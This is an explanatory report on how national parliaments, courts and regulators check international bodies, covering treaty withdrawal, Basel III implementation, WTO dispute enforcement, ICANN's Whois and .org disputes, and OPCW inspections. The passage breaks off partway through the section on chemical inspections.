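Withdrawal ends a body's authority over a country, but constitutions often set out how a country joins a treaty and not who can decide to leave it. This question arose in Britain after the 2016 referendum on EU membership. The government planned to notify the EU of Britain's withdrawal without a vote in Parliament, using the royal prerogative, the powers ministers hold without needing a statute. These powers normally include making and ending treaties, because in a dualist country a treaty does not change domestic law.

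Gina Miller, an investment manager, challenged this plan, and the UK Supreme Court ruled in her favour in January 2017 by eight votes to three. The majority reasoned that the EU treaties were different, because a 1972 act had made EU law a source of domestic law. Leaving would remove that source and the rights people had under it, and only Parliament could do that. The dissenting judges thought the 1972 act gave effect to EU law only while Britain was a member, so ministers would not override it by leaving.

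Within two months, Parliament passed a very short act with no conditions, which the House of Commons approved by 494 votes to 122 at the final stage. The ruling therefore did not change the result. It also does not apply to every treaty. Ministers can probably still leave an organisation on their own if its decisions reach British law only through separate domestic rules, as the Orbital Traffic Organisation's decisions do in Norland.

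South Africa's High Court went further a month later. In October 2016 the government had notified the UN that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, after a dispute over its failure to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, during a visit. The main opposition party sued. South Africa's constitution requires parliament to approve a treaty before it binds the country but does not mention withdrawal. The judges inferred that withdrawal also needed parliament's approval and ordered the government to revoke the notice. The government did so in March 2017, before the withdrawal could take effect.

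This ruling had a more lasting effect than the one in Miller. The government introduced a bill to leave but never got it through parliament and eventually dropped it. But a parliament can also approve leaving, as Burundi's did for the same court in 2016. The country left a year later.

The US Constitution gives the Senate a vote on making treaties but has no rule for ending them. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Presidents have since left other treaties on their own authority. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it.

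On 7 January 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies. His memorandum, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), cites his authority under the Constitution and US law but no specific statute. The law professor Jean Galbraith explains in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that most of the 66 are not treaty organisations. Many are informal groups, which a government can leave by no longer attending. Others, such as the International Law Commission, are parts of the UN, which the United States is not leaving. For these, withdrawal means that the US stops taking part and paying, as far as the law permits. The US still has a legal duty to pay its regular UN dues, but it is far behind on them.

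A few of the withdrawals have larger legal consequences. The most important is from the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate approved and every other country has joined. The convention lets a member leave on one year's notice. Galbraith thinks it is not fully settled whether a president can withdraw alone, but she expects it to happen. The list also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee, which is based in Washington, and she asks whether the United States will keep recognising the committee's privileges and immunities.

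A later president could reverse much of this. Galbraith argues that a president might rejoin the climate convention by relying on the Senate's 1992 approval, which still stands, although nobody has tried this. If she is right, an American president can both leave and return without a new vote in Congress. That makes it harder for other countries to rely on American membership. She thinks the remedy has to begin with a Congress that is less partisan and more involved in such decisions.

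## How do national checks work in trade and in finance?

The bluntest check a country has on an international body is to leave it, but most countries check these bodies while remaining members. Finance and trade show how, and proposals for an international AI body often take one of them as a model. In finance, the Basel Committee's standards are soft law, so regulators and legislators can change them when writing them into national law. In trade, the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are binding treaties, and a member that loses a dispute may face retaliatory tariffs. But courts in Europe and the United States refuse to apply those agreements against their own governments' measures, and the United States has stopped the WTO's highest tribunal from hearing cases.

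### How a Basel standard becomes national law

A bank's capital is money from shareholders and retained profits that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Under the Committee's standards, a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and must have capital worth at least a set percentage of the total. Large banks may calculate many of the weights with their own models, which tend to give lower totals than the standard formula.

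In December 2017 the Basel Committee finished Basel III, the package it began after the 2008 financial crisis, by limiting how much banks could lower their capital requirements with their own models. Under the new "output floor", a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a requirement of 8 per cent, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion.

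*Global Administrative Law* (Barr and Miller, 2006) follows an earlier package, Basel II, through each stage of this process. The American delegates came from the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), its New York branch and two other federal agencies that supervise banks. Congress had authorised the agencies in 1983 to reach understandings with foreign supervisors, but nobody had chosen a lead agency, so the delegates spoke for themselves and not for the United States. Congress also could not easily use the budget to put pressure on the agencies, because the Fed is funded by interest from its securities and one of the others by fees from the banks it examines.

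The Basel Committee negotiated its first accord, of 1988, in closed meetings. For Basel II, it published a first draft in 1999 and received more than 200 letters. It received 259 comments on a second draft in 2001, which was 541 pages long with its supporting documents. It received 187 on a third draft in 2003. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, objected that the new rules would discourage lending to small firms, and the Committee then lowered the capital charge for those loans.

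While the talks were still going on, the American agencies asked for comments on the 2003 draft and on the position they should take in Basel. More than 25 of the 125 replies came from community organisations, whereas only one such group had written to the Committee about the 2001 draft. The agencies decided to require about ten of the largest banks to use the most advanced version of Basel II and to leave most others under the old accord. They postponed this plan when a study showed that capital would fall much further than they had expected.

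In the European Union, the Commission, which drafts EU laws, had to turn the Basel standard into a directive, and a committee of the European Parliament proposed 887 amendments. Parliament had already complained that the Basel accords were created "without any form of democratic mandate or control" on its part.

Since 2012 the Committee has run peer reviews, in which teams of officials from other members compare each member's rules with the standards. It publishes a grade for each review. In December 2014 it graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", the second lowest of four grades, partly because they exempted many derivatives trades from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption when it rewrote its rules ten years later.

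### Do these checks help or hurt?

Barr and Miller concluded that the Basel process, though far from ideal, could be a model of accountable international rulemaking. Domestic comments changed both the global standard and how countries adopted it. Openness in Basel also helped domestic checks by letting American banks, community groups and members of Congress see what the negotiators were discussing. Public disputes between American agencies gave outsiders another view of the talks. Barr and Miller conceded that large financial institutions had sent most of the comments to Basel, and that congressional hearings are a rather weak form of control.

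Pierre-Hugues Verdier, who co-wrote the survey of 101 countries' treaty rules, thinks domestic accountability is much of the problem, a case he summarised in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009). He argues that regulators answer to institutions at home, so they serve domestic interests instead of pursuing the best policy for the world as a whole. They usually lack the authority to trade a concession on bank capital for one on another subject, so they settle disagreements by weakening the standard or adopting what powerful states want. They then face pressure to depart from the agreed standard. His main example is the 1988 accord, which raised bank capital around the world in the early 1990s. Banks then gradually won looser treatment from their national regulators, and the Committee could do almost nothing about it.

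Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) defends networks against Verdier's criticism, citing achievements in bank capital, accounting standards and the mutual recognition of drug approvals. Verdier accepts some of these kinds of successes. He had found that networks do well where countries' interests converge, as when regulators help one another investigate securities fraud, and badly where somebody has to bear a cost. *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (Verdier, 2013) adds that stricter rules adopted after a crisis tend to weaken over time.

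Barr and Miller ask whether people within a country can influence the international standard, whereas Verdier asks whether the standard survives that influence. The final part of Basel III is a test of both arguments.

### The final part of Basel III

The Committee wanted its members to apply the 2017 package from January 2022, then gave them an extra year because of the pandemic. In July 2023 the three American banking agencies proposed their version. Barr, by then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the work, so he had to take a Basel standard through the domestic process he had praised as an academic.

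Barr's proposal would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19 per cent. Banks campaigned against it, partly through television advertisements, and argued that the agencies had not published the data behind it. In March 2024 Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, told a House committee to expect "broad and material changes". That September Barr outlined a milder version that would have raised requirements by about 9 per cent, but the agencies never issued it.

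Michelle Bowman succeeded Barr as vice chair in 2025. On 19 March 2026 the agencies replaced his proposal with three new ones, described in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). One carries out the rest of Basel III for the largest banks, another revises the rules for nearly all other banks, and the third changes the surcharge on the biggest and most complex banks. The agencies expected total capital in the banking system to fall modestly, and this time they published aggregated data with the proposals.

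Estimates for the largest banks vary because they count different parts of the package.

| What the estimate covers | Change in required capital | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 proposal | up 19% | Roland |
| Basel III part of the 2026 package alone | up 1.4% on average, for some banks | Mondaq |
| 2026 package, probably without the stress-test changes | down 2.4% | Roundtable Weekly |
| 2026 package with the surcharge and stress-test changes | down 4.8% | Roland |

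The first and last figures come from Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*. The others come from Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* and from *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026) in Roundtable Weekly, an industry newsletter. The stress tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised its changes to them on 30 September. The agencies expect the second proposal to cut capital requirements by 3 per cent for regional banks with assets between $100 billion and $700 billion, according to Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026).

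The American rules were still pending on 1 December 2026, almost four years after the Committee's deadline. Bowman testified that day that the Fed was preparing to finish them (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

Barr and Miller were right that the domestic stage matters, since public comment and pressure from Congress turned a large increase in required capital into a small cut. Verdier was right about who would use that stage. But a lower total requirement does not by itself put the United States in breach of the Basel standard. The 2023 proposal went beyond the Committee's minimum in places, and the American surcharge on the biggest banks has long been higher than the Committee requires. The Basel part of the new package would still raise required capital slightly. Peer reviewers could reasonably find the new rules about as faithful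 to the standard as the old proposal.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, has gone to court, accusing Bowman of meeting the heads of large banks in secret to influence the proposals. *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reports that the Fed asked a federal judge in November to dismiss the case because the rules were not yet final. If the judge agrees, opponents will be able to challenge the final rules but not, at least for now, the alleged meetings.

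### Delay spreads to Europe

EU legislators passed their version in 2024, and most of it has applied since January 2025. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that its draft would raise banks' minimum requirements by 6.4 to 8.4 per cent on average by 2030. The legislators softened the output floor for loans to companies without a credit rating, and set the floor to phase in gradually until 2030.

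They also let the Commission postpone the rules on trading risks if other large markets fell behind. The Commission used this power in 2024 and again in 2025, which moved the start from January 2025 to January 2027. Both times it cited the competitive position of European banks and uncertainty about the United States.

In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, moved its start date from January 2025 to July 2025, then to January 2026 and then to January 2027. It attributed the last of these delays to uncertainty over American plans and to concerns about competitiveness and growth. In a 2023 act, Parliament had made the growth and competitiveness of the British economy a secondary objective for the regulator, subject to alignment with international standards. The authority later put off until 2028 the part that lets banks use their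 own models for trading risks. It expected the whole package to raise major banks' requirements by less than 1 per cent.

The British and European regulators had legal authority for each delay and explained their reasons publicly. Their explanations fit Verdier's prediction closely, because each regulator was protecting its own banks from a disadvantage that another regulator had created. Canada, which had applied the package early, paused increases to its output floor in February 2025 until further notice. The Committee had no sanction for any of this and could only repeat that members should implement the standard in full and as soon as possible.

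The package has still not collapsed. Japan has applied it to its internationally active banks, the EU has most of it in force, and even the American proposal moves towards it. Although it has no legal force, it has raised requirements in several countries, but by less and later than agreed.

### Congress instructs the insurance negotiators

Domestic checks on Basel mostly come after the delegates have agreed. For insurance, Congress tried to act before an agreement was reached. States regulate insurers in the United States, but both state and federal officials take part in the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, a network much like the Basel Committee. When the association began to write a global capital standard, state regulators and many American insurers feared that federal negotiators would accept something close to the European rules.

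Section 211 of a banking act passed in May 2018 set conditions on those negotiators. The Fed and the Treasury's insurance office are to reach a consensus with the state regulators before they take a position on an international insurance proposal. They must also press for more public access to the association's meetings. Before they agree to any final capital standard, they must study its effects on American consumers and markets, take public comments and report to Congress. The act required yearly reports and testimony until the end of 2024.

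A duty to reach consensus is a stronger check than a hearing, because the negotiator needs someone else's agreement before the talks end. It would be hard to enforce, however. Congress put the duty in a list of findings, and when President Trump signed the act, he said he would treat that passage as a preference because the Constitution lets the president decide the objectives of negotiations.

The association adopted its standard in December 2024, shortly after concluding that a method favoured by the Americans could be a basis for comparable results. This method adds up the requirements that already apply to each company in an insurance group. American insurers can therefore probably avoid the European approach. The statute may have strengthened the negotiators' position, but the association had agreed to consider the American method in November 2017, six months before the statute became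 law.

### Why courts will not apply WTO rules

A WTO ruling is harder for a country to dilute than a Basel standard. If one member thinks another has broken the agreements, it can ask for a panel of trade experts, and until 2019 either side could appeal to a standing tribunal called the Appellate Body. A member found to have broken the agreements must bring its measure into line with them. If it doesn't, the member that brought the complaint can ask for permission to raise tariffs on its goods.

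In most large economies, an importer cannot challenge a tariff in a national court on the ground that it breaches WTO rules. The EU's position comes from *Portugal v Council* (1999). Portugal had voted against an EU decision that opened the European market to textiles from India and Pakistan, and it asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision for breaching WTO rules. The court held that, in principle, it does not use those rules to judge the legality of EU measures.

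The court gave two main reasons. First, the WTO agreements require members to comply in the end, but they leave room for negotiation, and a member that has lost a dispute can offer compensation for a time. If a court struck down the offending measure, the EU's legislators and negotiators would lose that option. Second, some of the EU's most important trading partners did not let their own courts enforce the rules. If European courts did, the EU would have less room for manoeuvre than those partners.

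The court allows exceptions where an EU measure expressly refers to a WTO rule or implements a particular WTO duty, and these have mattered mostly in cases about anti-dumping duties. It has kept to the main principle even after a WTO ruling. In 2005 it refused to let a Belgian importer of bananas from Ecuador rely on a decision that the EU's banana regime was unlawful, although the EU's deadline to comply had passed. Three years later, in *Kadi*, it annulled an EU measure that implemented a Security Council decision. In both cases the court was protecting the EU's legal order from outside control, but only Kadi obtained a remedy.

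A weakness of the argument from reciprocity is that if every court waits for the others, none will enforce the rules, even if all the governments made the same promise. The argument from negotiation is stronger, because the agreements provide for compensation and retaliation until a member complies.

American courts reach the same result by reading a statute. Corus Staal, a Dutch steelmaker, objected to how the US Commerce Department calculated anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on goods sold in the United States below their home price. Suppose a steelmaker charges 100 at home and makes two American sales, one at 90 and one at 110. Its average American price is also 100, so on average it has not dumped. Under a practice called zeroing, the department counted the first sale as a margin of 10 and the second as zero, not minus 10. It therefore found dumping of 10 on sales of 200, or 5 per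 cent.

The WTO's Appellate Body had already ruled against zeroing in a case against the EU. In *Corus Staal v Department of Commerce* (2005), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for trade cases, held that WTO decisions did not bind the United States or the court. It would not overturn the Commerce Department's use of zeroing because of a WTO ruling unless the political branches had adopted that ruling through the procedure Congress had set.

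### The American route for a lost case

Congress set that procedure in the Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994, which brought the United States into the WTO. The act gives American statutes priority over the WTO agreements and lets only the federal government challenge an American measure for breaching them. It provides different routes for compliance, depending on what the ruling requires.

If the ruling concerns a duty on particular goods, the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, may ask the Commerce Department for a new decision that complies with the ruling. After consulting committees of Congress, the Trade Representative can order the department to apply the new decision, but does not have to. The decision covers only goods that arrive from then on. If an agency would have to change a general rule or practice, it must publish the proposed change, take comments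 and normally wait 60 days while the committees consider it. The committees may hold a nonbinding vote on the change. If complying would require changing a statute, only Congress can do that.

Corus eventually won by this route. The EU brought its own WTO case against zeroing and won, and in 2007 the Commerce Department recalculated the duty on Dutch hot-rolled steel without it. The margin came out at zero, so the department revoked the duty. Corus's own lawyers had been unable to get this result, but the change did not apply to steel that had already been imported.

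Congress is slower to act on WTO rulings, and sometimes it does nothing. One law paid the proceeds of anti-dumping duties to the American companies that had asked for the duties. The WTO ruled against it in 2003, the EU and Canada raised tariffs in response in 2005, and Congress repealed it in 2006. Congress has never made the changes needed to comply with a 2001 ruling about Japanese steel. The United States was still filing status reports on that case at a meeting on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

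This arrangement gives elected officials most of the control and private companies almost none. A foreign exporter needs its government to bring a WTO case, win it, and press the United States to respond. American companies that benefit from a duty can take part in every later stage through the comment period and the committees.

### The empty Appellate Body

The WTO's Appellate Body is meant to have seven judges, three of whom hear each appeal. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus for four-year terms, renewable once, so any country can block an appointment. In 2016 the Obama administration opposed a second term for one judge, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked all appointments. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear an appeal.

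The emphasis of the American complaint has varied. In 2018, AFP's *WTO chief urges US to avoid paralysing trade system* (2018) reported that Trump's officials thought the rulings unfairly favoured developing countries such as China. The formal case is that the Appellate Body departed from the agreements by creating rights and obligations that members had never accepted. In the autumn of 2026 the United States listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Zeroing has long been a prominent grievance, because American officials believe the negotiators deliberately left the question open. The formal case resembles an ultra vires objection, but no court has decided it, so the United States has been judging its own complaint.

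The Biden administration kept up the refusal, as has the second Trump administration. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) recorded the hundredth refusal on 25 September 2026. In November, Colombia put the proposal forward for the 102nd time on behalf of 132 members. They argue that the WTO's dispute rules require members to fill vacancies as they arise, so a country may object to a candidate but not to having a tribunal at all. The United States replied that it could not accept a fully working Appellate Body while members were still discussing reform.

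The refusal lets a losing country block a ruling by appealing "into the void". Members do not adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a tribunal with no judges stays pending indefinitely. The head of the WTO's legal division counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States filed one in October 2020 against a ruling that its tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. Indonesia did the same in 2022 after losing to the EU over its ban on exports of nickel ore.

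Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a myth that the system no longer functions. She told The Jakarta Post and other reporters that members still settle disputes through committees, negotiations and panels. The newspaper's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases despite the paralysis. But the WTO numbers its disputes in sequence, and Brazil's latest complaint against the United States is the 646th. If the 55 cases cover the whole period since the Appellate Body stopped working, members brought about 590 in the previous 25 years, so the rate has dropped from roughly 24 a year to eight. The pandemic and the growing number of tariffs that governments justify on security grounds may also have contributed.

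Other members have found partial substitutes. In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others set up an interim arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals between participants, and Okonjo-Iweala wants Indonesia to join. In 2021 the EU changed its law so that it can retaliate against a country that appeals a ruling to the defunct Appellate Body and has not accepted arbitration. Neither measure provides an appeal in disputes with the United States.

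American officials could reasonably claim that the refusal worked as a check, since it ended the rulings they objected to. But it has not produced the reform they say they want, and Okonjo-Iweala said in 2026 that the talks were moving "much more slowly than we'd like". The executive branch also disabled the tribunal without a vote in Congress. The House has voted twice under the 1994 act on leaving the WTO, and rejected the idea by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005.

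### The two regimes compared

| Point of control | Finance: Basel Committee | Trade: WTO |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | No treaty for a legislature to approve. Congress authorised American regulators to take part in 1983. | Legislatures approve the agreements and can attach conditions in the implementing law, as Congress did in 1994. |
| Instructing delegates | Regulators largely instruct themselves, with some consultation and hearings. For insurance, Congress told federal negotiators to agree a position with the states. | Governments instruct their delegates. Decisions need consensus, so one member can block appointments. |
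| Implementing | The main check. Regulators or legislators can soften, delay or narrow the standard. | Agencies or legislators decide whether and how to comply with a ruling. |
| Litigating | Courts can review the domestic rule once it is final. | EU and US courts will not generally strike down a measure for breaching WTO rules. |
| Refusing or leaving | A poor grade in peer review, and possible loss of access to foreign markets. | Retaliatory tariffs, unless the loser appeals into the void. |

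### Who pays when a state refuses

In trade, a government that refuses to comply with a ruling rarely bears the cost itself. After the EU failed to comply with WTO rulings against its banana import regime, the United States imposed duties of 100 per cent in 1999 on a list of unrelated European goods. European banana traders kept the benefit of the regime, while the duties hit firms such as FIAMM, an Italian battery maker. FIAMM sued the EU for its losses, but the Court of Justice rejected the claim in September 2008, six days after its judgment in *Kadi*. It held that the EU was not liable for the consequences of breaching WTO rules and that exporters have to accept this kind of risk.

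Taxpayers sometimes pay so that their country can keep a policy that lost a trade case. Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies and was ready to retaliate, so in 2010 the United States agreed to give a Brazilian cotton fund about $147 million a year while Congress kept the subsidies. A final payment of $300 million closed the dispute in 2014.

A small country may get nothing from winning a trade case. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Higher tariffs on American imports would mostly have hurt its own consumers, and the United States did not open its market.

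In finance the harm from a national check is harder to see, and it also depends on the size of the country. A small country that ignores Basel standards puts its own banks at a disadvantage, because the Fed will admit a foreign bank only if supervision in its home country meets Basel levels. Foreign regulators have not shut out American banks in this way, whatever the United States does about Basel III. When the United States delays, other regulators tend to delay as well to protect their own banks. These delays leave borrowers, taxpayers, deposit insurance funds and others exposed if a thinly capitalised bank fails. Many of them are in countries whose regulators wanted the stricter rule.

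## What happened when countries checked bodies that govern a technology?

A Basel standard or a WTO ruling reaches a company only after the company's government has acted on it. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, deals with companies directly through contracts. International inspectors looking for chemical weapons or undeclared nuclear work even enter private plants. National institutions have checked both ICANN and the inspectors.

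### ICANN's legal form and its own reviewers

The ending of an internet address, such as .com or .org, is called a top-level domain. For each domain, a single registry keeps the master list of names, and companies called registrars sell the names to the public. ICANN has contracts with the registries and registrars for generic domains such as .com, but it has little control over national ones such as .de. The contracts require the companies to follow certain policies that ICANN adopts after they sign.

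Until 2016 the US government supervised part of ICANN's work through a contract. ICANN (2020) accepts that, as a Californian non-profit, it is still subject to regulation by the state's attorney general, who supervises charities. Other governments advise it through a committee, but ICANN's board can reject their advice.

ICANN also has its own review procedures, under which people who think it has broken its rules can ask the board to reconsider or bring a claim before an independent panel that works like an arbitration tribunal. The panels' authority used to be weak. ICANN (2014) argued to one panel that the panel's declarations were not binding, and quoted an earlier panel that had described its own findings as advisory. The bylaws that the board adopted in May 2016, as American supervision was ending, call for "binding, final resolutions" that courts can enforce, and offer the process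 as an alternative to the civil courts. However, ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) exempt the terms of certain agreements from this kind of challenge.

Claimants have won cases against ICANN without getting the decision they wanted. In 2019 ICANN removed the limits on what the registries for .org and .info could charge, and Namecheap, a registrar that buys names from them, asked for independent review. CircleID's *Removal of Price Caps for .ORG and .INFO Found Improper by IRP* (2023) reports that the panel found the decision invalid and in violation of ICANN's bylaws and articles of incorporation. ICANN's board then reconsidered and left both contracts without price limits. BTW Media reports that in July 2025 a California court declined to turn the panel's recommendations into orders. In a dispute over who should run .web, a panel unanimously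 found that ICANN had acted unfairly, according to a press release from the winner, Afilias. But BTW Media notes that panels often don't grant an application or cancel a contract.

Independent review therefore makes ICANN explain itself to a forum that can judge it, but the consequences are modest. National institutions have had more effect in two cases, one in Germany and one in California.

### The contact details that EPAG stopped collecting

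Whois is a service for looking up who is behind a domain name. For this service, ICANN's standard contract required registrars to collect each domain holder's name and address, as well as the names, addresses, emails and phone numbers of a technical contact and an administrative contact.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, lets companies collect only the personal data they need for specified purposes. EPAG, a Bonn registrar in the Tucows group, told ICANN that from that date it would collect only the domain holder's details. Techdirt's *ICANN's Pre-emptive Attack On The GDPR Thrown Out By Court In Germany* quotes EPAG as saying that it might have no legal basis for handling the details of contacts with whom it had no relationship, and that it risked heavy fines.

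ICANN applied to the regional court in Bonn that same day for an injunction ordering EPAG to keep collecting everything. Immunity had been an issue for the European Patent Office, but it was not one here because ICANN had brought the case itself. ICANN's contract provided for arbitration and named Los Angeles as the place to ask a court for urgent orders. The Bonn judges held that this clause could not prevent a German court from hearing such a request if it otherwise had jurisdiction.

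The Landgericht Bonn (2018) rejected ICANN's application four days after it was made. The court accepted that the contract required the extra contact data, but the contract also required EPAG to obey the law, so ICANN could insist on it only as far as it was lawful. ICANN then had to show that it needed the data, and it did not persuade the court. Domain holders had always been free to enter themselves in all three roles, and nobody had refused to register a name for that reason. The court reasoned that if the extra contacts had been necessary, ICANN could not have done without them before. Holders could still volunteer the information.

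ICANN had also compared Whois to the public trademark registers that exist under international agreements. The judges replied that the agreements give those registers a legal basis that Whois lacks. If governments had written Whois into a treaty, the court would have had to consider how the treaty fitted with EU law. But ICANN had only a contract between two companies, which could not authorise something that a statute forbids.

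ICANN appealed and asked the higher court in Cologne to refer the meaning of the GDPR to the European Court of Justice if it was in doubt. Higher Regional Court of Cologne (2018) refused on 1 August because its decision did not depend on the GDPR. Murphy (2018), in *No Verfügungsanspruch for ICANN in GDPR lawsuit*, quotes the court's reasoning that EPAG could ask holders for the missing data later if a court found that it had to. In September, the Cologne court rejected ICANN's request to reconsider, according to ICANN (2018).

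These rulings denied ICANN an urgent order, but no court decided in full proceedings whether collecting the contacts would break EU law. ICANN's general counsel complained that the Bonn ruling had not given the clarity ICANN wanted, according to Domain Incite's *Court denies ICANN’s GDPR injunction against Tucows*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, did not settle the matter either. ICANN (2018) told the Cologne court that the board had confirmed in a letter that collecting the contacts was compatible with the GDPR, but Silicon Republic's *ICANN incurs the wrath of EU data regulators under GDPR rules* reported that the board had called ICANN's plans "fundamentally flawed".

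### Did the German courts change ICANN's rules?

On 17 May 2018, twelve days before the German court in Bonn ruled, ICANN's board changed its rules by adopting a temporary policy for all registries and registrars. They still had to collect all the data, but a member of the public who looked up a name might now get only technical details and an anonymous way to contact the holder. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2018) give the GDPR as the reason. The board feared that without a common policy each company would comply in its own way and the system would fragment.

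European privacy regulators had criticised Whois since 2003 with little result. The GDPR added fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. It also seems to have given European regulators more influence over ICANN than governments had through their advisory committee. ICANN's board acknowledged that its plan might conflict with some of the committee's advice, particularly given guidance from the privacy regulators. It adopted the plan anyway, and delayed formally rejecting the advice only because the committee had asked for time to clarify it.

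The temporary policy could last only a year, so ICANN had to start work on a permanent one. Under ICANN's resulting *Registration Data Policy* (2026), registrars no longer have to collect an administrative contact and may choose whether to ask for a technical one. If a holder gives a technical contact, the registrar must explain that a general address without anyone's name is enough. These rules are close to what EPAG had wanted. The board adopted most of the recommendations behind the policy in May 2019, but the policy took full effect only on 21 August 2025.

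ICANN changed what registrars publish before any court had ruled, so that change came from the GDPR and not the lawsuit. The lawsuit may have helped to change what registrars collect. The working group began in July 2018, after the Bonn judges had questioned the need for the contacts. ICANN would also have found it awkward to keep imposing a duty on everyone else that it could not enforce in Germany. But the group had been told to comply with the GDPR and to examine the legal basis for collecting data, so it might have dropped the contacts anyway. ICANN's history of the policy refers to the GDPR and does not mention the German case.

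The new policy applies to every ICANN-accredited registrar, including those with no European customers. Companies may also hide personal data where no law requires it, if they have a commercially reasonable purpose. An EU regulation therefore changed the service for users in countries that had no part in making that law. Police and trademark owners in those countries now have to request data they used to look up in open Whois records.

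### The sale of .org

The registry for .org is the Public Interest Registry (PIR), a non-profit corporation in Pennsylvania. The Internet Society, another non-profit, set it up after ICANN chose the society's bid to run .org in 2002. On 13 November 2019 PIR announced that the society had agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The sale would turn PIR into a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. *As ICANN meets to decide .org's fate, California AG says billion-dollar deal* (Murphy 2020) puts the price at $1.13 billion.

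PIR's contract required ICANN's written consent to the change of control, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold it. In January 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, sent ICANN a subpoena for information about the sale. On 15 April he wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval".

Becerra (2020) based his argument on ICANN's articles of incorporation, which commit it to promoting the global public interest in a stable internet. He objected that PIR would lose the non-profit character for which ICANN had chosen it, that Ethos had not disclosed enough about its investors and plans, and that the debt could endanger the registry. He also criticised ICANN for removing the price limits on .org, although more than 3,000 public comments opposed this and about half a dozen supported it. He promised to take whatever action was necessary to protect non-profits,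 but Murphy noted that he did not specify a remedy.

ICANN's board was due to consider the sale on 17 April. Domain Name Wire (2020) reports that the board was ready to decide, but that ICANN abruptly dropped the item after the letter and agreed with PIR to move the deadline to 4 May. The board refused its consent on 30 April.

ICANN's board wrote in *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) that the letter supported its refusal of the sale but "does not alone determine or require this outcome". The board gave several other reasons. The debt would serve the seller and the investors, not the registry. Ethos had never run a registry. It had offered to create a council to protect .org users, but PIR's board would approve its members, and ICANN would have to enforce the council's powers. Authorities in Pennsylvania had not yet decided whether PIR could become a for-profit company.

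ICANN's conduct before the letter partly supports this account. It had asked PIR for more information three times and agreed to four extensions of the deadline. The board had held a public forum in March, and most of the comments it received raised concerns. But the board also had a legal motive to list reasons of its own. PIR could have sued if the refusal was unreasonable, and a court might not have accepted an official's letter as sufficient reason. Becerra's continuing investigation, which the board cited, made the refusal easier to defend.

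The letter almost certainly caused the final delay. It probably also made the refusal more likely, because approval would have put ICANN in open conflict with its own regulator. Nobody knows how the board would have voted on 17 April without the letter, so we can't say whether it changed the result.

Becerra could intervene only because ICANN is a Californian charity. The .org registry had more than 10.5 million names, many belonging to organisations in other countries, whose governments had no such power and could only write letters, as anyone could. Becerra and most commenters wanted the same result, so the imbalance did little visible harm this time. Another attorney general could use the same powers against a decision that most .org users supported.

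### How inspectors enter an American chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Some industrial chemicals can also serve as ingredients for nerve agents, so OPCW inspectors visit civilian factories. Most visits are routine inspections of sites that a government has declared. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused country has no veto, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

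The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 with 28 conditions, and Congress passed an implementing act in October 1998. For example, suppose the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chooses a factory in Ohio for a routine inspection because the factory makes a chemical that could be used to make a weapon.

The OPCW must notify the US government at least 48 hours before its team reaches a site of this kind, and at least 120 hours before for sites that handle less dangerous chemicals. The government gives the owner written notice of the purpose of the visit, the basis for choosing the site and the inspectors' names. An FBI agent accompanies the team. The act bars officials of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from the visit, so that the owner need not worry that it will lead to a pollution case.

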